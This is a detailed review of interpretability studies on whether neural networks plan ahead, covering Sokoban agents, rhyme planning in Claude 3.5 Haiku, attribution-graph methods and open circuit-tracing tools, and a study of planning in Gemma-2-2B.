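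The same probe helped to explain why idle time improves play. Near the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. The plan was less accurate when such a circle began than at the same point in other episodes (an F1 score of 0.51 compared with 0.68), and it then improved about 60% faster. Forcing the agent to idle for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the agent with a smaller penalty for standing still, it stood still more often, and the total time it spent in cycles, including idle steps, stayed about the same. Training seems to have rewarded most of the circling because it gives the network more ticks before a move that cannot be undone.

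### Steering a second agent down the longer route

Bush and colleagues trained another DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, about an eighth as long, and gave it a symbolic description of the board instead of coloured pixels. Their probes are even simpler. Each uses the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square to predict either the direction in which the next box will leave that square or the direction from which the agent will next enter it. A probe can also predict that this will never happen.

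Probes on the second layer's activations had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four push directions. Probes given the raw board scored about 0.4, even when their input also included the eight neighbouring squares. The agent's activations therefore contain information that a linear probe cannot easily compute from the board.

The researchers also tested whether the plan might be a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes on a whole layer's activations to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters but did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The plan appears to specify what will happen at particular squares, but not when.

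To test whether the agent uses the plan, they built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal, which is either to walk to the part of the board that holds the boxes or to push one box to a target. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares of the short route and, at the start of the long route, the vector for the direction that leads into it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

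Edits to the third layer succeeded in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels. With vectors from untrained probes, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The difference was smaller in the first layer, where the pushing edits worked in 56.2% of levels, compared with 31.5% for vectors from untrained probes.

This is a better test of a plan than changing the next move, because the edits cover squares that the agent has not reached yet. In the published examples, the decoded plan switched to the long route within four steps. But the levels were 25 handmade designs of each type, rotated and reflected to make 200, and the researchers repeated the "never" edit at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues say that only their more precise edit has visible effects on hard levels. They also say that Bush and colleagues evaluated their probes on toy levels. That is true of the interventions, but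 the probe scores come from 1,000 ordinary levels.

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million of its first 50 million training steps and found that copies with better probe scores also gained more from five idle steps. The correlation is strong, but most abilities improve during early training, so it is weaker evidence than the interventions.

### Two verdicts on search

A network can have a plan without having searched for it. It might produce one route directly from the level's appearance, or produce a route and fix it when something is wrong.

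Bush and colleagues cite the way the plan develops as evidence that the agent searches. They decoded the plan after each tick and saw routes extend forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In one level, the first decoded route pushed a box down a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the path the agent needed to get around it and push it further. Over the following ticks, a longer route that worked replaced this one. They describe the process as parallel bidirectional search, in which the agent evaluates routes and changes those that fail. With 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan also predicted the agent's later behavior more accurately.

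Taufeeque and colleagues set a stricter standard, defining a search algorithm as one that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. They looked for a representation of each plan's value and did not find one. A probe could predict the agent's overall estimate of its future reward almost perfectly, but they think it did so by counting the squares the agent was going to visit. The idle time a level required also had little relation to how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense.

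Taufeeque and colleagues also describe a level in which the probe first showed one route for a box and later another. The two teams disagree about whether such a revision shows evaluation. The examples alone cannot settle this, because an agent that repairs a single plan would produce similar pictures. The probes are also poorly suited to the question because they give only the most likely direction for each square. If two rival routes leave the same square, the picture shows only one.

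### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels, 32 in each layer, of the agent from the 2024 study. They found that many can be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

Twenty channels describe box pushes in this way, ten describe the agent's own movements, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, some mark targets or relay the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

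Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and the second push then moves to a short-term channel.

To see how the agent builds the plan, it helps to look at one of the quantities that each layer computes at every tick:

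o = tanh(W₀ ∗ e + W₁ ∗ h₁ + W₂ ∗ h₂ + b)

Here e is the encoded board, h₁ is the output of the layer below, h₂ is the layer's own output from the previous tick, and ∗ means applying a kernel at every square. The W and b terms are learned. The plan depends mainly on the kernels in W₀, W₁ and W₂.

- **Starting a route.** Kernels in W₀ respond to boxes, targets and the agent, and activate path channels on or next to them.
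- **Extending it.** Kernels in W₁ and W₂ copy activation to the next square. In a "right" channel, one kernel extends the route to the right, away from the box, and another extends it to the left, back from the target. Weaker kernels pass activation to the channel for a different direction, which makes a turn.
- **Stopping.** Walls, targets and boxes contribute negative numbers, which keep the route from running past them.
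- **Dropping a dead end.** If a route runs into a wall, the negative number there spreads back along the route through the same kernels that built it. This weakens the route and lets an alternative grow.
- **Choosing.** Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so the strongest direction wins.

### A box with two equally short routes

A small level, simplified from one the researchers tested, shows how these parts work together. The box is at A1, the target is at C3, and there is open floor all around. The arrows show the two simplest routes, each four pushes long.

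| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | box: ↓ or → | → | ↓ |
| **2** | ↓ | | ↓ |
| **3** | → | → | target |

At the start, the kernels that respond to the box activate both "down" and "right" at A1. The kernels that respond to the target activate the two pushes that could bring a box onto it, "right" at B3 and "down" at C2.

The extension kernels then extend each route from both ends. "Down" spreads from A1 to A2, and "right" spreads backward from B3 to A3, which completes the route along the left and bottom edges. Likewise, "right" spreads from A1 to B1, and "down" spreads backward from C2 to C1. Both routes are now present, and the turning kernels strengthen the corners where their halves meet.

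But the box can leave A1 in only one direction. "Down" and "right" have similar strengths there, and each reduces the other. In this agent the "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more, so "down" stays active while "right" and the rest of its route fade. In the level the researchers used, this happened within the agent's first few steps. When they set the kernels connecting the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

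The agent still has to turn a route for the box into a move of its own. To push a box down, it must stand on the square above, so the "agent down" channel copies the "box down" channel shifted up by one square. Other channels pick out the entry at the agent's current position and pass it to the output.

### Tests of the account

The researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the channels recompute whatever they could from the current board. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels lowered the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Since the groups differ in size, the researchers also tried random sets of 37 path channels, and the drop was 41.3%. The agent seems to keep its plan mainly in the path channels.

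They then edited the channels directly to make the agent take a different action. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe, and editing the agent channels worked in 53.2%, compared with 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one. This is fair for the agent's movements, but the margins of error for the two box figures overlap, and the probe had already found most of the box representation that affects the agent's actions.

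The researchers ran a more specific test on dead ends. In one large level, the route growing back from the target reached a fork, went straight on and ended at a wall. Negative activation then spread back to the fork, and the other branch grew until it met the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the route stayed and the final plan ran through the wall. They repeated this in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a square with negative activation. The change prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative activations in short-term channels, such as the competition between directions.

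The account also predicted how to repair one of the agent's failures. The 2024 study had adapted the agent to larger boards by replacing its output stage, but the agent could not solve zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15. It failed because activation in the channels fades as a route gets longer, and training on small boards never required the kernels to carry it further. Multiplying the kernels' weights by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. This supports the account, since a mistaken one would have been unlikely to suggest such a simple repair.

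Parts of the agent's behaviour remain unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first, and the account does not explain how it switches. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change which route the agent takes, for no apparent reason.

### What the agent compares

The 2024 study found no sign of several plans held at once, and no mechanism for choosing between them. The later study found both, along with kernels that extend routes from each end. Bush and colleagues were right on these points, and Taufeeque and colleagues now also describe the algorithm as bidirectional.

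It is less clear that the agent compares plans by their predicted outcomes. To test this, the researchers started the agent with two partial routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The agent chose the longer route, although every extra step reduces its reward. When the long route had three squares left and the short one had two, it chose the short one.

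The agent tends to choose whichever route connects first, or the one with the stronger activation if two connect at the same time. It doesn't calculate how long each route is, but it normally ends up with short ones because activation crosses them in fewer ticks. Whether this counts as search depends on how broadly "evaluate" is defined. The agent does a simple form of evaluation by rejecting routes that hit walls, but it does not rank the working routes by expected reward, as the 2024 definition would require.

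This affects the 2025 paper's larger claim that the agent proves the existence of "mesa-optimizers", trained networks that themselves pursue a goal through internal reasoning. The agent builds routes towards targets and discards some that fail. But the evidence is incomplete if an optimizer must also compare the value of its options.

### How independent the two teams were

The two original agents differ in training length and input format, so the Sokoban result was replicated on a separately trained model. The analysis was less independent than the training. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author of both papers, and according to the current version of the 2024 paper, its probe layout and some of its prediction targets were adapted from Bush and colleagues. If this way of describing a plan is misleading, both studies could be wrong for the same reason. The path channels reduce that concern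 because the researchers found them by inspecting the network and confirmed much of the account from its weights, but these channels come from the 2024 agent.

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same structure in four more DRC(3,3) agents that differed only in their random seed. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original agent. All four had similar extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. The researchers based this comparison on how well channels predicted moves and on the pattern of the weights, and did not repeat the interventions.

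Both teams also studied networks other than DRC(3,3). In DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick per move, Taufeeque and colleagues obtained an F1 score of 0.72 for future box directions. The plan improved with idle time, as in the larger agent, but was worse at predicting distant moves. They also trained a ResNet, a convolutional network with no memory between moves. Their probe reached an F1 score of 0.85, about as high as in the larger DRC, and the plan developed from layer to layer within a single pass. It did not improve from one move to the next, because the network recomputes it each time. The paper's introduction calls this representation causal, but the paper reports only probe scores for the ResNet.

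Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a nine-layer DRC with one tick per move, a one-layer DRC with nine ticks, and a ResNet. They also studied a DRC in Mini PacMan, but describe those probe results as preliminary. They consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

All of these networks process the board with convolutions, so their activations keep its layout, and a plan can be stored at the positions of the squares it concerns. Guez and colleagues also tested an LSTM whose memory had no such layout. It solved 74% of unfiltered levels, compared with 99% for DRC(3,3). A network without a built-in spatial layout might plan differently or not at all, and a language model writing a couplet has no such layout.

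## March 2025: the rhyme finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the open tools that followed

A language model has no board-like layout, so it would have to store a plan for the end of a line at an earlier token and keep it available until the line is nearly complete. Lindsey and colleagues initially hypothesized that Claude 3.5 Haiku improvises instead of planning, and they examined the carrot couplet to see how.

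### The carrot couplet

The prompt was "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", choosing the most likely token at each step. The researchers then drew an attribution graph to trace "rabbit" back to the features that had made it likely.

An important group of features was active at the newline token, before Claude had written any of the second line. If Claude had improvised, the important features should have been at the end of that line, where features for the rhyme and the meaning would together favour "rabbit". Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for rhyming with "eet", "it" or "et", which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The features for these words then fed into features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit"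 as the next token.

To test this, the researchers changed features at the newline in Claude itself. They suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme, injected features for other words and rhymes, and measured the probability of different last words. These changes strongly affected the last word. One injected feature, which the researchers had found in another poem, stood for "green". It responds to that word in many kinds of text, even when it is misspelled.

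They also varied the position of the intervention, pushing the "rabbit" and "habit" features down and the "green" feature up at one token after another. This affected the last word only when they did it at the newline.

A second graph covered the word "like", in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features at the newline promoted features that are normally active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit". They then sampled the whole second line 500 times under each intervention and found that its structure changed to fit the new ending.

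For a broader test, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, which would be 35 lines out of 50 if every poem received both words. After the first line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line makes sense but no longer rhymes, so the injected word overrode the rhyme scheme. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare". The feature may represent the animal as well as the word, or the scoring may have been slightly generous.

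The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that Claude may not always plan. They also say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

### How an attribution graph is built

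The companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*, explains the method, mostly using a smaller model with 18 layers. It starts with a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. The CLT computes feature activations a(ℓ) at each layer ℓ much as an ordinary transcoder does, and sets those below a threshold to zero. Its imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is the sum of what the features up to that layer write to it:

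ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k → ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ

The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it missed a substantial part of what the MLP layers do.

One could simply replace the MLP layers with the CLT and study the resulting model, but the errors build up from layer to layer. In the 18-layer model, the best replacement gave the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected replacement for each prompt:

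1. They run the original model on the prompt and record how much attention each head pays to each position, along with the scaling factors that keep the activations in a normal range. They hold all of these fixed.
2. At each layer and position, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation. This "error node" makes the output identical to the original model's on this prompt, but it has no interpretation.
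3. They compute how strongly each token, feature and error node affects each later feature and the output. These effects are the edges of the graph.
4. They prune the graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.
5. They label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

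The third step depends on the first. With attention and scaling fixed, the path from one feature to another is linear, meaning that doubling the activity of the first doubles its contribution to the second. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the edge is

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of the source on this prompt. The weight w is

w(s → t) = Σ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e_t

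summed over the layers ℓ from the source's layer up to the one before the target's. Here d_s(ℓ) is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the vector that t uses to read from the residual stream. The matrix J(ℓ) describes how a change at the source's position carries over to the target's position through the attention heads and the running total. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if that input exceeds its threshold.

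Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "rabbit" feature at the newline has an activation of 5, and a single attention head at the end of the second line gives the newline a weight of 0.4. At a weight of 1, each unit of "rabbit" would add 2 to the input of the feature that promotes "rabbit" as the next token. Then w is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the edge is 5 × 0.8 = 4. If all the other edges add up to −0.5, the total input is 3.5, which is above a threshold of 3, so the later feature is active. Without the "rabbit" feature at the newline, the input would be −0.5 and the later feature would be inactive.

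The corrected replacement always gives the original model's output on the prompt it was built for, but it may not reach that output in the same way. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes in both the replacement and the original, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The evidence for the rhyme finding therefore comes mainly from the interventions on Claude.

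### What fixed attention leaves out

The invented example takes the head's weight of 0.4 as given, but in the real model the head computes this weight from the activations at both positions. Perhaps the rhyme features at the newline raised it from 0.05 to 0.4. At 0.05, the edge would be 0.5, the total input would be zero, and the plan would have no effect on the last word. Those rhyme features would therefore be essential, but the graph would not show this because it records what information moved between positions, not why the heads moved it.

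The published examples show signs of this problem. Ameisen and colleagues had the 18-layer model complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had minimal influence in the graph, and they suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar gap when Claude gave the opposite of "small" in French, where a crucial interaction between "antonym" and "large" seems to work by redirecting attention.

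For the couplet, the graph shows that the end of the second line receives information from the newline. It can't show why attention heads at the end of the line attend to the newline, which is one of the main things we want to know about a plan stored at a particular token.

Keeping attention fixed may also affect the test of different positions. Ameisen and colleagues kept it fixed during their interventions too. If Lindsey and colleagues did the same when they moved the intervention from token to token, a "green" feature injected at another token could influence the last word only if the attention heads were already reading from that token. A position that could hold a plan might then appear inactive in the test. This doubt applies less to the 25 poems because Claude wrote new lines, which required new attention patterns.

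### Four claims in one result

The rhyme finding is often treated as a single result, but it combines four claims. Researchers who stress-tested a replication in 2026 distinguished the first three:

- An intervention at a single token position changes the rhyme.
- That position is the newline.
- A plan for the word is present there.
- The plan shapes the words between the newline and the rhyme.

A replication in another model could confirm some of these and not others.

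The evidence that the newline position matters is clear but narrow. The published comparison of positions covers only the carrot couplet, and it uses features the researchers had identified as planning features at the newline. The graph begins at "it", so information about the rhyme must also be present there, but in features for sounds. The comparison therefore shows where these word features have an effect, but it does not rule out that other changes elsewhere could alter the rhyme.

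The claim most likely to be specific to Claude is that the plan is located at the newline. The newline is a convenient place for a plan because it comes after the whole first line and before any of the second, but nothing in the experiment suggests that other models must use it.

Injecting "green" at the newline shows that Claude will write towards a word if someone places its feature there, but not that Claude normally places one there itself. To show that, we need to know which features were active without interference and what happens when they are suppressed. We have both for the carrot couplet. The researchers found no planned word in about half of the poems, so the 70% success rate measures how often an injected plan works, not how often Claude plans.

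The researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which pushes the model away from "rabbit" as well as removing the plan for it. This could exaggerate how much Claude relied on the plan, although it would not by itself explain why the model switched to "habit", the other candidate in the graph.

The claim about the words in between is the most interesting and has the least systematic support. The graph for "like" and the suppression test agree, but both concern the same couplet. The lines from the 25 poems are uneven. In a poem about books, the injected "rabbit" produced pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit", which prepares the ending well. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the new lines were "who tried to be helpful and green" and "Who loved to chat like a rabbit", whose last words seem tacked on. Lindsey and colleagues published samples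 like these but no measure of how well the lines lead up to their endings.

### Testing the method on a known mechanism

Outsiders could not repeat the experiment on Claude, but they could check the tool. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025), using GPT-2 Small, an old 12-layer model from OpenAI, and a task whose mechanism other researchers had already partly worked out.

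The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. In 2023 Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small that work together on this task, suppressing years below the starting year and promoting years above it.

Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, wrote its own version of the graph algorithm and drew a graph for this one prompt. It then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years to see what the most influential features did. The graph correctly showed information flowing from the "11" to the final position, and several features promoted larger numbers. Goodfire therefore found relevant parts of the mechanism without the laborious experiments of the 2023 study.

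But the features did not look much like a general rule for "greater than". The strongest one mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. Another was active only for starting years between 6 and 14, and a third only for 11. One influential feature promoted small numbers, which is wrong for the task. Another promoted even numbers after odd starting years. It seems to respond to opposites in general, since it was also active before the second half of phrases like "pros and cons".

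The texts that activated a feature most strongly did not always match its effect in the task either. Judging by its top texts, the strongest feature seemed to track the largest year in a sequence, but its effect on the output hardly depended on the starting year. This matters for the rhyme finding because researchers label features such as "rabbit" largely by reading their top texts. Lindsey and colleagues supported their labels with interventions, whereas Goodfire measured only each feature's direct contribution to the output.

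Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts might give a cleaner picture. It analysed features only at the final token, so it did not use the method's ability to trace interactions between positions, on which the rhyme finding depends. The check is good evidence that a CLT can pick out relevant features in a small model, but it does not test whether a graph can locate a plan several tokens before the planned word.

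### What outsiders could use

On 29 May 2025, two months after the Claude paper, Anthropic released code for the method in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. Participants in its fellowship programme led the work together with Decode Research. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting library. In models with up to 14 billion parameters, the library finds and displays attribution graphs and lets users change the features.

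Users can try the library without writing code by drawing graphs for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3 4B on the website Neuronpedia. They can also run the Gemma model on a free Google Colab machine. By August 2025, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

Hanna and colleagues used the library on Gemma-2 2B to repeat two other case studies from the Claude paper. One concerned the language of the output. In the other, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph contained features for Texas, just as in Claude. The researchers set these to −4 times their value and raised features for California to ten times theirs. The top answer changed from "Austin" (44% probability) to "Sacramento" (30%). The open tools can therefore reveal and change an intermediate step in a model with 2 billion parameters, but this example does not test planning because the answer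 is the very next token. All four authors worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and two had helped to lead the original research, so these were not independent replications.

The library needs transcoders for the model being studied, and these are harder to provide than the code. Most public ones are per-layer transcoders, each of which approximates a single MLP layer. At the time of the paper, these covered Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) were available only for the Gemma and Llama models.

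Ameisen and colleagues compare cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders by replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that they can trace back to the prompt through features without passing through error nodes. On one example prompt, a CLT with 10 million features scored 0.61, and per-layer transcoders with the same total scored 0.37. A single CLT feature can often cover several steps that would otherwise need a chain of per-layer features, which breaks if any feature is missing.

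In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) made it easier for others to train CLTs. Their software trained one for Llama-3.2 1B on 300 million tokens of text in 17 hours, using eight H100 processors. Compression reduced the storage needed for the model's activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. They report a replacement score of around 0.8 for GPT-2 and the Llama model, similar to earlier CLTs. The training still requires expensive hardware, but a well-equipped university group could manage it.

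These CLTs are much smaller than the ones Anthropic trained:

| Language model | CLT features | Trained by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Anthropic's 18-layer model | 10 million | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2.5 million | Hanna and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2 1B | about 1 million | Draye and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Small | about 590,000 | Goodfire |

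The counts aren't directly comparable, because a smaller model may represent fewer things. But missing features are a particular problem when searching for planned rhymes, because the transcoder must have a suitable feature for each word the model might plan. A search that finds no plan in Gemma may therefore have missed one, since it uses a twelfth as many features as the CLT, which still left half of Claude's poems unexplained.

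Transcoders may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of the Claude paper's case studies using a model's own neurons, with similar results. More transcoders have also become available for other models. Neuronpedia now lists Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders and transcoders from Google DeepMind for the Gemma 3 models. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026), Yang, Xiong and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders for Gemma-3 4B on images as well as text. Neuronpedia also hosts a tool from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that includes attention in its graphs, whereas Draye and colleagues still hold attention fixed.

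### The joint review and its patchwork of rhymes

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint review of what they had found with these methods. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write that the new implementations "have reproduced many of the findings" of the Claude paper. EleutherAI had written its own library and Goodfire had an internal version, so the algorithm, at least, no longer depended on one team's code.

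The review's examples include the Dallas question, the opposite of "small" in French and Goodfire's work on years. None reproduces planning in rhymes, though this doesn't mean that anyone had tried and failed. According to the review, the behaviours found in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Claude, and work on larger models was continuing. Its list of open questions includes when models form plans, how rich those plans can be and how models represent them.

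The review does contain one observation about rhyme. To predict a word that rhymes with "bent", models appear to use a mix of features. Some promote words ending in "-nt", some promote words ending in "-en" or "-es", and some are dedicated to words that rhyme with "-ent". The researchers don't know whether the models combine several rough rules or the transcoders have split one representation into pieces.

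Either possibility makes a negative result harder to interpret. If several overlapping features represent the rhyme, the others may still produce the same ending after the one with the clearest label is suppressed. The model would then appear not to depend on a plan, even though the intervention had removed only part of it.

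## August 2025: a small Gemma model rhymes without a detectable plan

In the same month as the joint review, Nainani and colleagues published a negative result of this kind. They gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-2-2B and found no sign that it planned its rhyme. They also ran the test on short programming tasks, and the model seemed to plan in some of them. Both results depend heavily on how the researchers define planning.

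### Two criteria

The definition applies to features from sparse autoencoders. Each feature has a direction d, the vector it adds to the activations when active. Let yₙ be the token the model is about to write and yₘ a later token.

The first criterion, **future-token encoding**, is that the feature points to yₘ. The researchers multiply d by U, the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

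scores = U d

The feature passes if yₘ has one of the K highest scores. The published examples use the top ten.

The second criterion, **precursor influence**, concerns cause and effect. At one layer, and at one token before yₙ, the researchers subtract a multiple of d from the residual stream,

x′ = x − αd, with α > 0

and let the model write the text again from there. Three things must follow:

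- The next token, yₙ, changes.
- At least one token between yₙ and yₘ changes.
- yₘ disappears from the output.

A model is planning for yₘ if a single feature, at one layer and token, meets both criteria. In the couplet, for example, a feature at the line break might have "habit" among its top ten tokens. Subtracting that feature would have to change the model's next word, change another word after that, and remove "habit" from the line.

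The researchers sort features into four classes. A planning feature meets both criteria for a token that is absent from the prompt. An improvisation feature points to a future token, but suppressing the feature affects that token only if they do so just before the model writes it. A feature that points to no future token is labeled "neither", although it may help in other ways, such as by maintaining formatting.

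The last label, "can't say", applies when the future token already occurs in the prompt, because the feature may then have more to do with the prompt than with a plan. It also applies when suppressing the features turns the output into nonsense. In one programming task, suppressing features for a minus sign produced line after line of quotation marks. This removed the future token, as the criterion requires, but it is not evidence for or against a plan. The researchers left all "can't say" cases out of their counts.

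### From millions of tests to a few clusters

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and the autoencoders, from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, provide 16,384 features for each. Testing every feature at every token of a 100-token prompt would take 26 × 16,384 × 100 tests. Nainani and colleagues put this at about 4.2 million, but the product is nearly 43 million. In either case, there are far too many to run, so they narrow the search in five steps:

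1. They find the circuit for the next token, the smallest set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction when all the others are set to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 candidates, each a feature at a particular token.
2. They discard candidates that do not point to a future token. They group the rest into clusters that share a layer, a position and a future token, with about 50 members each on average.
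3. They suppress each cluster as a whole, at several strengths, and keep it if the three changes follow and the output still makes sense.
4. Within each surviving cluster, they work backwards to find the earliest feature whose suppression still removes the future token.
5. They test the remaining features again at the moment when the model is about to write yₘ, to find those that matter only then.

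The first step also needs a shortcut, because switching off millions of features one by one would take too long. The researchers estimate the effect of setting a feature with activation a to zero as

effect ≈ −a · ḡ

where ḡ is the average slope of the next token's probability with respect to that feature, measured at ten points between a and zero. Most of the cost lies in the suppression tests, which took about 240 of the project's 250 hours of processor time.

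The description of the clusters isn't entirely consistent, because step 2 confines a cluster to one position while step 4 moves back through several. The code is public, so anyone repeating the work can check what it does.

### The couplet

Gemma followed the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers ran the pipeline on every token before "habit", and no circuit contained a feature that met both criteria.

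They then inspected the circuit for "habit", which has about 26,000 features. One group responds to sounds such as /t/ and /et/, and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab" or "must". Together these could well select "habit", which rhymes with "grab it" and names something a person feels compelled to do. Features that point to "habit" had a causal effect only at the final token. Unlike suppressing the planned word in Claude, suppressing these features did not change the words leading up to the rhyme.

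Nainani and colleagues treat improvisation as their "working hypothesis" when they discuss this result, but in their abstract they go further and say that Gemma solves the task through improvisation.

### Planning in code

The programming tasks come from MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems with tests that a correct program must pass. The researchers kept the problems that the instruction-tuned model solves and analysed the first 60. They classified the model as planning in 13 of these and improvising in 11.

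In one problem, the model has to sort a list of pairs such as ('English', 88) by their second item. Its program ends with this line:

`return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

Python counts from 0, so `x[1]` means the second item. The test applies when the model has written `sorted(marks` and is about to write the comma. The future token is the "1", which comes eight tokens after the comma and does not appear in the prompt. At the word "sorted", a feature in the first layer has "1" as its top token, so it meets the first criterion. When the researchers suppressed "1" features, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma and left out both `key=lambda` and the "1". The new program sorts by the first item and fails its test.

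Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model writes the comma because it intends to write "1" later. This is possible, but the three changes are not independent, because closing the bracket removes everything that would have followed inside it, whatever the feature represents. The missing text is also a stock phrase in Python, so the feature may only signal that a sorting rule comes next.

The paper describes two other cases in detail:

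| Task | Next token | Future token | Earliest feature | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort pairs by second item | comma | 1 | layer 0, at "sorted" | closes the bracket and sorts by first item |
| Compute the nth tetrahedral number | opening bracket | 2 | layer 0, at "find" | writes a wrong recursive formula |
| Form the largest number from given digits | digits | sort | layer 17, just before "digits" | looks for the largest single digit |

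In the second case, the feature at "find" can't be a plan for the "2" in this formula. The word comes from the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", and at that point the model has not yet processed the words that specify what the function should compute.

The third case is the most convincing. The word "sort" does not appear in the prompt, the feature is deep in the network, and the model seems to write `digits` because `.sort()` will follow. But this plan extends only two tokens beyond the next one.

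Some matches could also arise by chance. The top-ten lists for a circuit of 25,000 features contain 250,000 entries, and Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. Even if the lists were random, a given token would appear about once, and a program has many future tokens that could match. The suppression test should remove most false candidates, but the researchers describe no comparison with random features suppressed at the same strength.

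### Before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests, and Nainani and colleagues expected it to strengthen planning. They therefore gave the 24 classified tasks to the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has not had this training. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If the six failures were distributed at random over the 24 tasks, all six would be planning tasks about once in 78 tries. The difference is probably not due to chance, although the planning tasks may simply be harder.

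The researchers describe two ways the base model failed. For the tetrahedral number, it had features pointing to the correct "2" and also to a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus features produced the right formula. For the largest number, it aimed for "max" and never sorted the digits. Suppressing "sort" in the tuned version caused the same mistake.

The researchers conclude that instruction tuning refines planning instead of creating it. The two cases fit this view, but the researchers say only that the base model plans in "many" of the tasks. They also chose tasks that the tuned model solves, which excludes any that only the base model can solve.

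### How much the missing plan tells us

The couplet result comes from one poem, which is weak evidence that Gemma doesn't plan, because even in Claude about half of the poems showed no planned word. The prompt may also be close to the limit of what Gemma can do. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that the base version produced no rhymes on single-line prompts.

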